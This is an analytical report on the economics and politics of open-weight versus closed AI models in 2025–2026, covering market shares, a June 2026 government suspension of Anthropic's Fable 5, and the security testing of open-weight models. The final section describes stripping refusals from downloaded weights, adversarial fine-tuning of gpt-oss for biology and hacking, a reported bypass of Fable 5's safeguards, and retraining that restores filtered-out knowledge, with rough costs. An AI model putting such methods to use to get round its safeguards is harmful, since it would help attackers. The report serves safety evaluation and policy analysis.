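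Hard requests go to closed models, and so do some long coding sessions that a cheaper model could handle, because switching models means losing a caching discount. A provider that has just processed a long text charges about a tenth of the normal price to process it again, according to AT&T, but a new model has to process everything at full price. For example, if a coding agent has built up 200,000 tokens on a closed model that charges $5 per million for new input, each further step costs $0.10 to read from the cache. An open-weight model at $3 per million would charge $0.60 for the first step and $0.06 for each one after that. Ignoring output costs, switching saves money only if at least 14 steps remain.

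Other companies describe a similar division. DevRev, which makes customer-support software, told Gillin that open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on its own benchmark of business tasks, and that much self-service for customers and employees needs only a smaller model. On Vercel's gateway in June, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes are serious. A month later, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of coding tokens, but Anthropic still received more than four-fifths of coding spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). So users divide work between models within a single field, such as coding, as well as between fields.

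### Why so few had switched in 2025

A year earlier, people used open-weight models surprisingly little. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that closed models processed about 80% of tokens and earned more than 95% of revenue, although open models cost roughly a sixth as much and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science.

To estimate what this cost users, the two economists looked for closed models that were "dominated", meaning that some open model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that if everyone using a dominated model switched to the better one, average prices would fall by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would have been $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

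That figure is probably too high. It uses benchmark scores to measure usefulness, which tends to overrate open-weight models, and it leaves out the cost of testing a replacement and rewriting prompts. The data also come from a platform with just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users may care about factors other than price and scores, and describe the forgone savings as the value users implicitly place on those factors. They suggest switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models, but could not separate their effects.

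Developers in the Mozilla survey most often named the cost of computing as an obstacle to using open models, followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), the difficulty of deploying and scaling a model (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Developers who had given up on open models cited cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them. The main difference was that those who had given up cited operational problems more often.

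Professional developers also got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames poor tooling, since larger companies did no better than small ones at putting open models into production. This is plausible, but developers may also choose open models for more experimental projects, which are less likely to reach production anyway.

Some companies are reluctant to use foreign models. AT&T uses models from Google, Nvidia and Meta but none from DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose risks it was still evaluating, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. Many gateway customers evidently don't share this concern. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

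On OpenRouter itself, the open-weight share of revenue rose from about 4% in Nagle and Yue's data to just over a quarter in late 2026, which removes much of the puzzle. Agents are one likely reason, because small price differences add up when software reads a million tokens an hour. Open-weight models also became good enough to run agents. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 drew heavy use on Vercel's gateway in July at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, so their customers were paying for ability as well as saving money.

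Switching has become routine too. In July alone, three in four of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their model mix. By November, models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). These changes came within a few months of one another, so the usage data cannot show how much each contributed.

OpenRouter's mix of customers may also have changed. The platform handled 25 times as many tokens as the year before, and some newcomers may have joined because they wanted cheap open-weight models. If so, its open-weight share would have risen even if no existing customer had switched. Menlo puts open models at 19% of usage in the wider market, which is still much like what Nagle and Yue found.

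### Replacement or added use

Sales of closed models have grown sharply, so open-weight models are not simply replacing them. Menlo's estimates imply that businesses' annual spending with the frontier laboratories rose from about $16.5 billion to $122 billion in a year, as the laboratories' share of a much larger market rose from 50% to 69%. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, while open-weight models came to process most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway.

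Closed use grew even on OpenRouter, where the shift in share was largest. Total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Combined with the shares, this gives:

- closed models: 5.4 × 0.69 = 3.7 trillion tokens, rising to 250 × 0.22 = 55 trillion, or about 15 times as many;
- open-weight models: 5.4 × 0.31 = 1.7 trillion tokens, rising to 250 × 0.78 = 195 trillion, or more than 110 times as many.

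Most open-weight use in late 2026 cannot have moved over from closed models, because closed models were doing far too little work a year earlier. Interconnects expects open and closed models to develop as separate economies, with a few closed companies selling products that are very hard to copy and a larger open market whose revenue is spread among many firms.

Even so, closed companies might have grown faster without open weights. AT&T is a good example. Even if open models took 40% of its 45 billion daily tokens, the remaining 27 billion would be more than three times its total use in 2025. But according to PYMNTS, the company aims to keep its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat. Open models at AT&T are meeting growing demand that would otherwise have raised the closed companies' income.

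Vercel writes that demand for Kimi K3 was "new rather than diverted", because older Kimi models lost little traffic when K3 arrived. That shows only that K3's users had not come from other Kimi models, and does not rule out that they came from Claude or GPT. In the same report, Vercel notes that K3 and GLM-5.2 had begun to do work that closed models used to do, and that the four largest frontier laboratories' share of spending fell to 89% after seven months at 93% or more.

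Google's figures look more like replacement. Its share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July while total volume grew by 59%, so Google's token count fell by about 29%. Vercel reports that most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, mainly in personal assistants. Part of the decline may have been the end of a temporary surge in Google's traffic that spring. Closed models can also replace one another. Kitson reports that nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and that more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

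More recent data are harder to interpret. In August the share of Vercel's tokens going to models from outside the four open-weight developers fell from 64% to 44%, so the number of these tokens also fell unless total volume grew by at least 45%. On OpenRouter, weekly spending has lagged behind token growth since early October. This could mean that customers have started to replace closed models on a larger scale, or only that most new work is going to cheap models.

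A small amount of substitution could substantially reduce closed companies' revenue. Open-weight models account for 56% of tokens and closed models for 44%. If a quarter of the open-weight tokens would otherwise have gone to closed models, closed companies would have sold 32% more tokens (14 more for every 44 they sold). At their average price, their revenue would also have been 32% higher, although open-weight models took only 14% of spending. The loss would be smaller if these customers had chosen cheap closed models such as GPT-5 Nano. Nobody knows the true fraction, and Dean Ball's argument that open weights discourage investment depends heavily on it.

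Menlo's finding that 55% of new AI spending comes from new budgets doesn't measure what fraction of open-weight use replaces closed models. It compares AI spending with spending on other software and on labour, and a company can pay for an open-weight model from a new budget even if it would otherwise have bought a closed one.

To determine how far users have switched, researchers would need records that follow the same customers over time and show which models they used for each kind of task before and after adopting an open-weight model. The records would have to include direct contracts with closed-model companies and use on private hardware. Otherwise, a customer who only changed how they accessed a model would seem to have switched models. Researchers could then compare adopters with similar customers who had not adopted an open-weight model.

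Even that comparison could mislead, because a company expanding its use of AI may buy more of both kinds. Sudden changes in price or availability are better evidence. After DeepSeek's price rise in August 2026, for example, some customers may have moved work to closed models, and others may have stopped doing that work. The first group would have been using DeepSeek as a replacement for closed models, and the second as an addition to them. The gateways have the logs needed to count both groups, at least among customers who buy both kinds of model through the same gateway, but they have published only totals. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested substitution in the other direction, from closed models to open ones, but customers had only just begun to use that model.

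## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, and which dependences remain

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 became available, Anthropic switched it off for every customer because of a US government order. Anthropic also switched off Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, and which only selected defenders of computer systems could use. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The suspension was a natural experiment on dependence, since customers suddenly lost a leading model without choosing to, but it was seriously flawed because a strong new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in the same week.

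### The order and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order immediately required a licence to give any foreign national access to the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Older Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

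The government's reason was reported second-hand. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the administration. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, the report made the White House worry about China's access to the model. 9to5Mac cites an Axios report that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. Others suspected a grudge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball could not tell whether the order was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security. The difference matters to customers because a second American supplier protects them if the government is targeting only Anthropic, but not if it applies the same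 policy to every American supplier.

Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in its tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

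If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to keep these particular flaws from attackers, since nobody can withdraw Kimi K2.7. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, and the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A method that gets a model to find simple flaws might lead to a method that works on harder flaws. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reply to the reported reason for the order, but it does not show that the two models needed no restriction.

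Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the export rules cover the release of a technology, and that a customer who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code. The same rules exempt widely disseminated software, which seems to fit published weights much better than a service.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 barred, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier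 access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

The suspension hurt foreign users of Mythos 5 most. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos 5's predecessor through Project Glasswing. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating the return of international partners, and no open-weight model could do the same work.

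### Did users move to open weights?

Users of Fable 5 had an easier fallback in Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 was suspended, it was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, so most customers were still using the older model and the rest could return to it. For many of them, Opus 4.8 was also a better choice than the open model GLM-5.2, which ranked second to it across three benchmarks of multi-hour coding, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a DeepLearning.AI news summary. The suspension is therefore little evidence of what customers would do if they lost a model they had built products on for a year, or lost every Claude model at once.

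GLM-5.2 reached Z.ai's paying subscribers on 13 June, the morning after the order. The site TensorFeed says in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that the two events "are not strictly connected", and the model must have been trained before the order. Z.ai took advantage of the timing by declaring that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules", and its shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, as Gordon reports.

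GLM-5.2's weights and API access followed on 16 June, so for three days Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 was not yet on OpenRouter. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* reports how much text OpenRouter's customers sent to Z.ai's models each day. The averages are as follows.

| Dates in June | Situation | GLM-5.1, billion tokens a day | GLM-5.2, billion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | Before the suspension took effect | 63 | 0 |
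| 13–15 | Fable 5 gone, GLM-5.2 not yet on OpenRouter | 43 | 0 |
| 16–18 | GLM-5.2 arrives | 267 | 194 |
| 22–30 | Fable 5 still gone | About 30 | About 300 |

Z.ai's traffic fell after the suspension and jumped only when the new model arrived. Two of the three days in between were a weekend, but GLM-5.1 still processed only 50 billion tokens on Monday 15 June. This is the best available evidence for separating the effect of the suspension from that of the new model, and it suggests that the suspension alone sent hardly anyone to Z.ai's existing model. It can't rule out that the suspension made people more eager to try the better model that followed. The brief surge in GLM-5.1 remains unexplained, though *Quantitative Analysis* suggests that software may have redirected requests automatically or that developers were trying out both versions.

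The same post concludes from weekly figures that GLM took Anthropic's customers, but much of GLM-5.2's new use may have come from other Chinese models. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June. Starting from the launch week exaggerates the decline. In the week before it, Anthropic had 19.1% of a much smaller total, so its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. Measured from the launch week, MiniMax lost 4.3 points, more than Anthropic's 3.1, and Tencent and DeepSeek each lost more than two.

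Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens from the launch week, while weekly traffic to Z.ai's models rose by almost 1.9 trillion. Even if all the lost traffic had gone to Z.ai, it would explain only about a sixth of the increase. The true loss could be larger, because Fable 5's traffic would probably have kept growing.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, about its April level. Daily use of GLM-5.2 grew roughly fiftyfold in two weeks, but any successful model can grow that much when measured from its first day. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, which was reason enough to try it, and customers still used it heavily in July, after Fable 5 had returned.

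The release and the low price are enough to explain most of the shift, and any additional effect of the suspension is too small or too hard to separate from theirs to measure. To isolate it, Vercel or OpenRouter would have to compare teams that used Fable 5 during its first three days with similar teams that did not.

### The response in Europe and Asia

Politicians reacted more strongly than customers. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and Finnish MEP Aura Salla said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both statements and gives figures on this dependence: the European Union relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, and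 the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

The French AI and Digital Council, in its note *Dependence Day?* (2026), called the suspension the arrival of a long-discussed "kill switch" and cited earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. The council defends open-weight models, partly because outsiders can audit them, but does not think downloading them is enough. It describes over-reliance on American or Chinese models as a first-order vulnerability, and says it would be risky for Europe to build only applications and leave the underlying models to others.

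Many of its proposals concern demand. The council wants public bodies to prefer European suppliers, and it wants rules that make it easier to switch suppliers. The European Commission had published a larger plan on 3 June, nine days before the order. That plan aims to invest €422 billion over a decade in chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, and to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble".

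Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence. That would protect it from problems at Anthropic but not from action by the US government, which was also reviewing OpenAI's model that month, according to Axios.

### Chips, data centres and hosting firms

A European hospital that moves from Claude to an open-weight model escapes the kind of order that Anthropic received, but it still needs processors, and most of those used to run large models are American designs. Mistral, the French company that Europeans most often name as their alternative, trained Large 4 in its own European data centres on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

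A cutoff of chips takes longer to affect users than a cutoff of a service. An export ban on a processor stops new purchases, but the machines already in the hospital's basement keep running, so their owner has years to find another supplier instead of 90 minutes. Buyers also have more choice than before. Meta has adapted Muse Spark Open to processors from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, though all four companies are American.

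Renting machines is less secure than owning them, because an American cloud company that runs GLM-5.2 for foreign customers could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The French council warns that putting the hardware on French soil would not prevent this. A customer who has kept a copy of the weights can take them to a host in another country if that host has spare capacity, but capacity would be scarce if thousands of customers moved in the same week.

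Faster service can also tie a user to one host. Amazon's Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on the company's standard cloud service and 2,200 in a faster mode that uses Amazon's own chips, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). Anyone can download Ergo, but a firm whose product needs the faster mode can't easily leave Amazon.

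### Licences and staff

A developer cannot delete a downloaded model, but the licence can set legal conditions on its use. Lambert compares the licences of the main open-weight models.

| Model | Licence | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's models | MIT, a standard open-source licence | Users must keep the licence notice |
| Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0, also standard | Users must keep the licence notice |
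| Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open | The developer's own | Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
| MiniMax M3 | The developer's own | Separate agreement above $20 million a year |
| GLM-5.3 | The developer's own | Security review for companies above $10 billion |

Most users will never reach these limits, but the limits affect them indirectly. A host that has to negotiate with Moonshot or Meta may charge more or drop the model, and competition among hosts is much of what a user gains by leaving a closed service. The terms can also tighten between versions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under one of the most permissive licences and added the security review two months later, with GLM-5.3. People who already had GLM-5.2 kept their rights to it. Google's terms for its first three generations of Gemma models went further and allowed it to restrict use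 remotely. Lambert notes that many of these terms have never come before a court. Ergo also has Amazon's own licence, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

Running a substitute also takes skilled people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find every tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. It also advised them to check their data-handling rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before sending the work to another model. A company that starts these tasks only on the day of a suspension may be offline for longer than it takes to download a model. The French council says France struggles to keep people who could do such work because it has few frontier AI jobs outside Mistral and AMI Labs.

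Suppose a product earns $20,000 a day but nothing while its model is suspended, which happens for 18 days once every ten years. The average loss is $36,000 a year. A tested fallback that prevents 90% of that loss is worth up to $32,400 a year, enough for several weeks of an engineer's time but far too little for a $200,000 set of processors. Such a firm should keep a tested open-weight model ready at a second hosting company, and leave private hardware to organisations that would lose more in a suspension.

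### Who will supply the next open weights

All of these measures protect access only to models that already exist. Users still depend on developers to release better ones, and for two years those developers have mostly been a handful of Chinese companies. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, six of the eight from 2023 and 2024 came from Meta or Mistral. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from China and one, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI.

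Developers can stop releasing open-weight models without any government order. Meta, once the leading Western source of these models, kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It returned to open weights in August with Muse Spark Open, which Zuckerberg presented as an answer to Chinese competition, but it still keeps the more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026). A Chinese developer that wanted more revenue could also stop releasing its weights.

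Three large models from outside China appeared between mid-October and the start of December 2026: Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo. Amazon's announcement of Ergo compares all three with Chinese and closed models. The scores below are percentages. The first column covers private tasks from Amazon's businesses, the second a software benchmark, and the third scientific work in a computer terminal.

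| Model | Amazon's private tasks | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 80.8 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Ergo (open-weight, US) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, China) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, previous generation) | 55.3 | 69.2 | 6.3 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, China) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 5.7 |
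| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, previous generation) | 40.8 | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open-weight, France) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open (open-weight, US) | 28.1 | 56.6 | 1.0 |

Developers tend to choose tests that suit their own models, and Amazon's private tasks may resemble the tasks it trained Ergo for. Mistral reports a much better result for Large 4, a near tie with GLM-5.3 on an index of coding agents. It also reports that in blind comparisons, people preferred Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's 78% of the time.

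The new models are useful as insurance even where they are weaker. Suppose there is a 30% chance, independently for each of five Chinese developers, that it will stop publishing weights within two years. The chance that all five stop is 0.2%. But they share a government, and if there is a 10% chance that it bans such releases, the chance of losing all five rises to about 10%. Adding a supplier in another country, with the same 30% chance of stopping, would reduce the chance of losing every source to about 3%.

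Mistral offers Europeans the most independence of the three companies, because the US government can restrict Amazon and Meta, the makers of Ergo and Muse Spark Open, before their next release. Amazon and Meta have more money than Mistral, though, and Amazon profits from cheap models when customers rent its machines to run them.

### Keeping a capability and keeping pace

Anthropic's customers fell back on Opus 4.8 in June. Six months later, Ergo beat Opus 4.8 on all three of Amazon's tests, and Mistral Large 4 came within two points of Opus 4.8 on two of them. Users satisfied with Opus 4.8's capabilities can now download a similar model from an American or Chinese company, or for some tasks from a French one, and keep it permanently. But nobody can download an equivalent of Opus 5.5, which led the best open-weight model by 20 points on Amazon's private tasks and by more than 25 on the science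 test.

A saved copy of a model also falls further behind the frontier over time. If new open weights stopped appearing tomorrow, a model now five months behind would be 17 months behind after a year. Forecasts of the supply of new open-weight models have been unreliable. In spring 2026 Lambert wrote on Interconnects AI that open models would specialise in cheap, automated work and that an open-weight Mythos was unlikely that year, but GLM-5.3 came fairly close to one in August.

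How much this matters depends on the work. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether Europe should pay for an all-out race to close a gap of a few percentage points, and would rather see it build smaller, more efficient models. Her advice is sound for the law firm's contract review, because last year's model still reads contracts as well as it did then. The French council has the better argument for a hospital's security team, because attackers will use the best model they can get, and a permanent copy of an old model is a poor substitute for access to a new one.

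## Laboratory tests: safeguards and security of open-weight models

An open-weight model can help people who want to do harm. It can also put honest users who switch to it at risk, for example by following instructions an attacker has hidden in an email. Developers and government institutes have tested for both problems, and the results vary widely between models.

### Refusals in a downloaded model

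Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cut the refusals of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to almost zero while preserving its abilities. Most people who want such a model don't even need to do this work. Hugging Face carries thousands of models with their refusals removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

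Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken refusals by accident, so a firm that adapts a model for customer service may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. Some developers publish separate filters to run alongside a model, but anyone who controls the machine it runs on can switch these off. Users can also remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made.

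Before releasing a model, a developer therefore needs to know what it can do once its refusals are removed. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of recent open models had instead reported how often the unaltered model refused.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High is the Preparedness Framework's threshold for helping novices.

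Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build an equally good model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI released neither version.

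They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent the most someone could get out of the closed model by jailbreaking it. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
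|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3–5 points better than R1-0528 with a browser |

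Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline on the long written answers but fell well short of it at finding errors in protocols.

Extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat the model on every test. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which training on hacking didn't fix.

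Repeated attempts could make up for some of this shortfall. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

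METR (2025), the organisation that measures time horizons, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR was satisfied with the response to five of its six urgent recommendations, but not to its request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them.

That omission matters because o3, the study's point of comparison, was close to High. It had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on finding errors in protocols. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High therefore depends heavily on gpt-oss's weakness in laboratory troubleshooting and on a threshold that outsiders cannot check. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its text, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.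 METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### What a comparison with other open models proves

The study is fairly good evidence about the marginal biological risk of gpt-oss in August 2025. If anything, it overstates that risk, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which could also have improved.

The evidence on hacking is thinner, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. In later tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark and 42.2% on another, while DeepSeek R1-0528, another open-weight model, solved 35.5% and 36.0%. So gpt-oss may have advanced open-weight hacking ability somewhat, even though it was far below the High threshold.

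Comparing a model with other open models cannot show that it is safe, because the baseline keeps shifting. Özcan and colleagues call the baseline a "moving target" and say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. The next developer can use those models as its baseline, although nobody has shown what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues share the concern and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

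The baseline has moved a long way. In 2025 gpt-oss failed in every simulated network unless it had hints, but a year later Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones. A developer whose new model only matched Kimi K3 could now truthfully say that it had not advanced the open-weight frontier. OpenAI's question of whether a model reaches High avoids this drift only if the threshold stays fixed, and outsiders can't verify that while the threshold is secret.

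The result also depends on the attacker the developer has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave this vague and should specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. OpenAI was clearer about skill and money, but its definition left out anyone with greater resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining.

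Zhang also cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The gpt-oss study has this limitation too. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a more inventive attacker might have achieved more.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full training data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

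The filter searches each document for terms on a list. If it finds at least two, it can discard the document or pass it to a small model that judges whether the content is a concern. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set, many of them harmless. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

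O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless, and some are poor tests of knowledge because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

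The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't weaken the filtered models' protection, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

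This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards but still not a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor. An attack ten times as long would cost only about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder to obtain. The relatively harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But an attacker who assembled such a dataset could share it or a model trained on it.

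Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. Even filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information can also read it, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a model that only repeats facts, but less so for one that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or work out why an experiment failed. They tested small models using only multiple-choice questions, so their results cannot show how much filtering would limit a frontier model at those tasks.

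OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. A plausible explanation is that a model can still learn most of the same material from half of a dataset, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the topic. A larger model may also learn more from the few documents that the filter misses.

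### What remains unsolved

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved problems, which they sort into five areas:

- **Training data:** which dangerous abilities filtering can prevent, how to filter many languages and kinds of media, and whether a model can work out dangerous things from harmless documents.
- **Training methods:** how to make a model resist later attempts to alter it.
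- **Evaluation:** how to test a model in the altered forms that attackers would use.
- **Release:** how to give access in stages, so that problems appear before the weights are public.
- **Monitoring:** how to trace altered copies and find out what people do with them.

Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. It has worked poorly against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests, and against some very narrow scientific topics. Hacking is a hard case because the knowledge used to break into a system also helps defenders protect it. Filtering, the most durable safeguard so far, may therefore be least effective against cyberattacks, where open-weight models have recently improved quickly.

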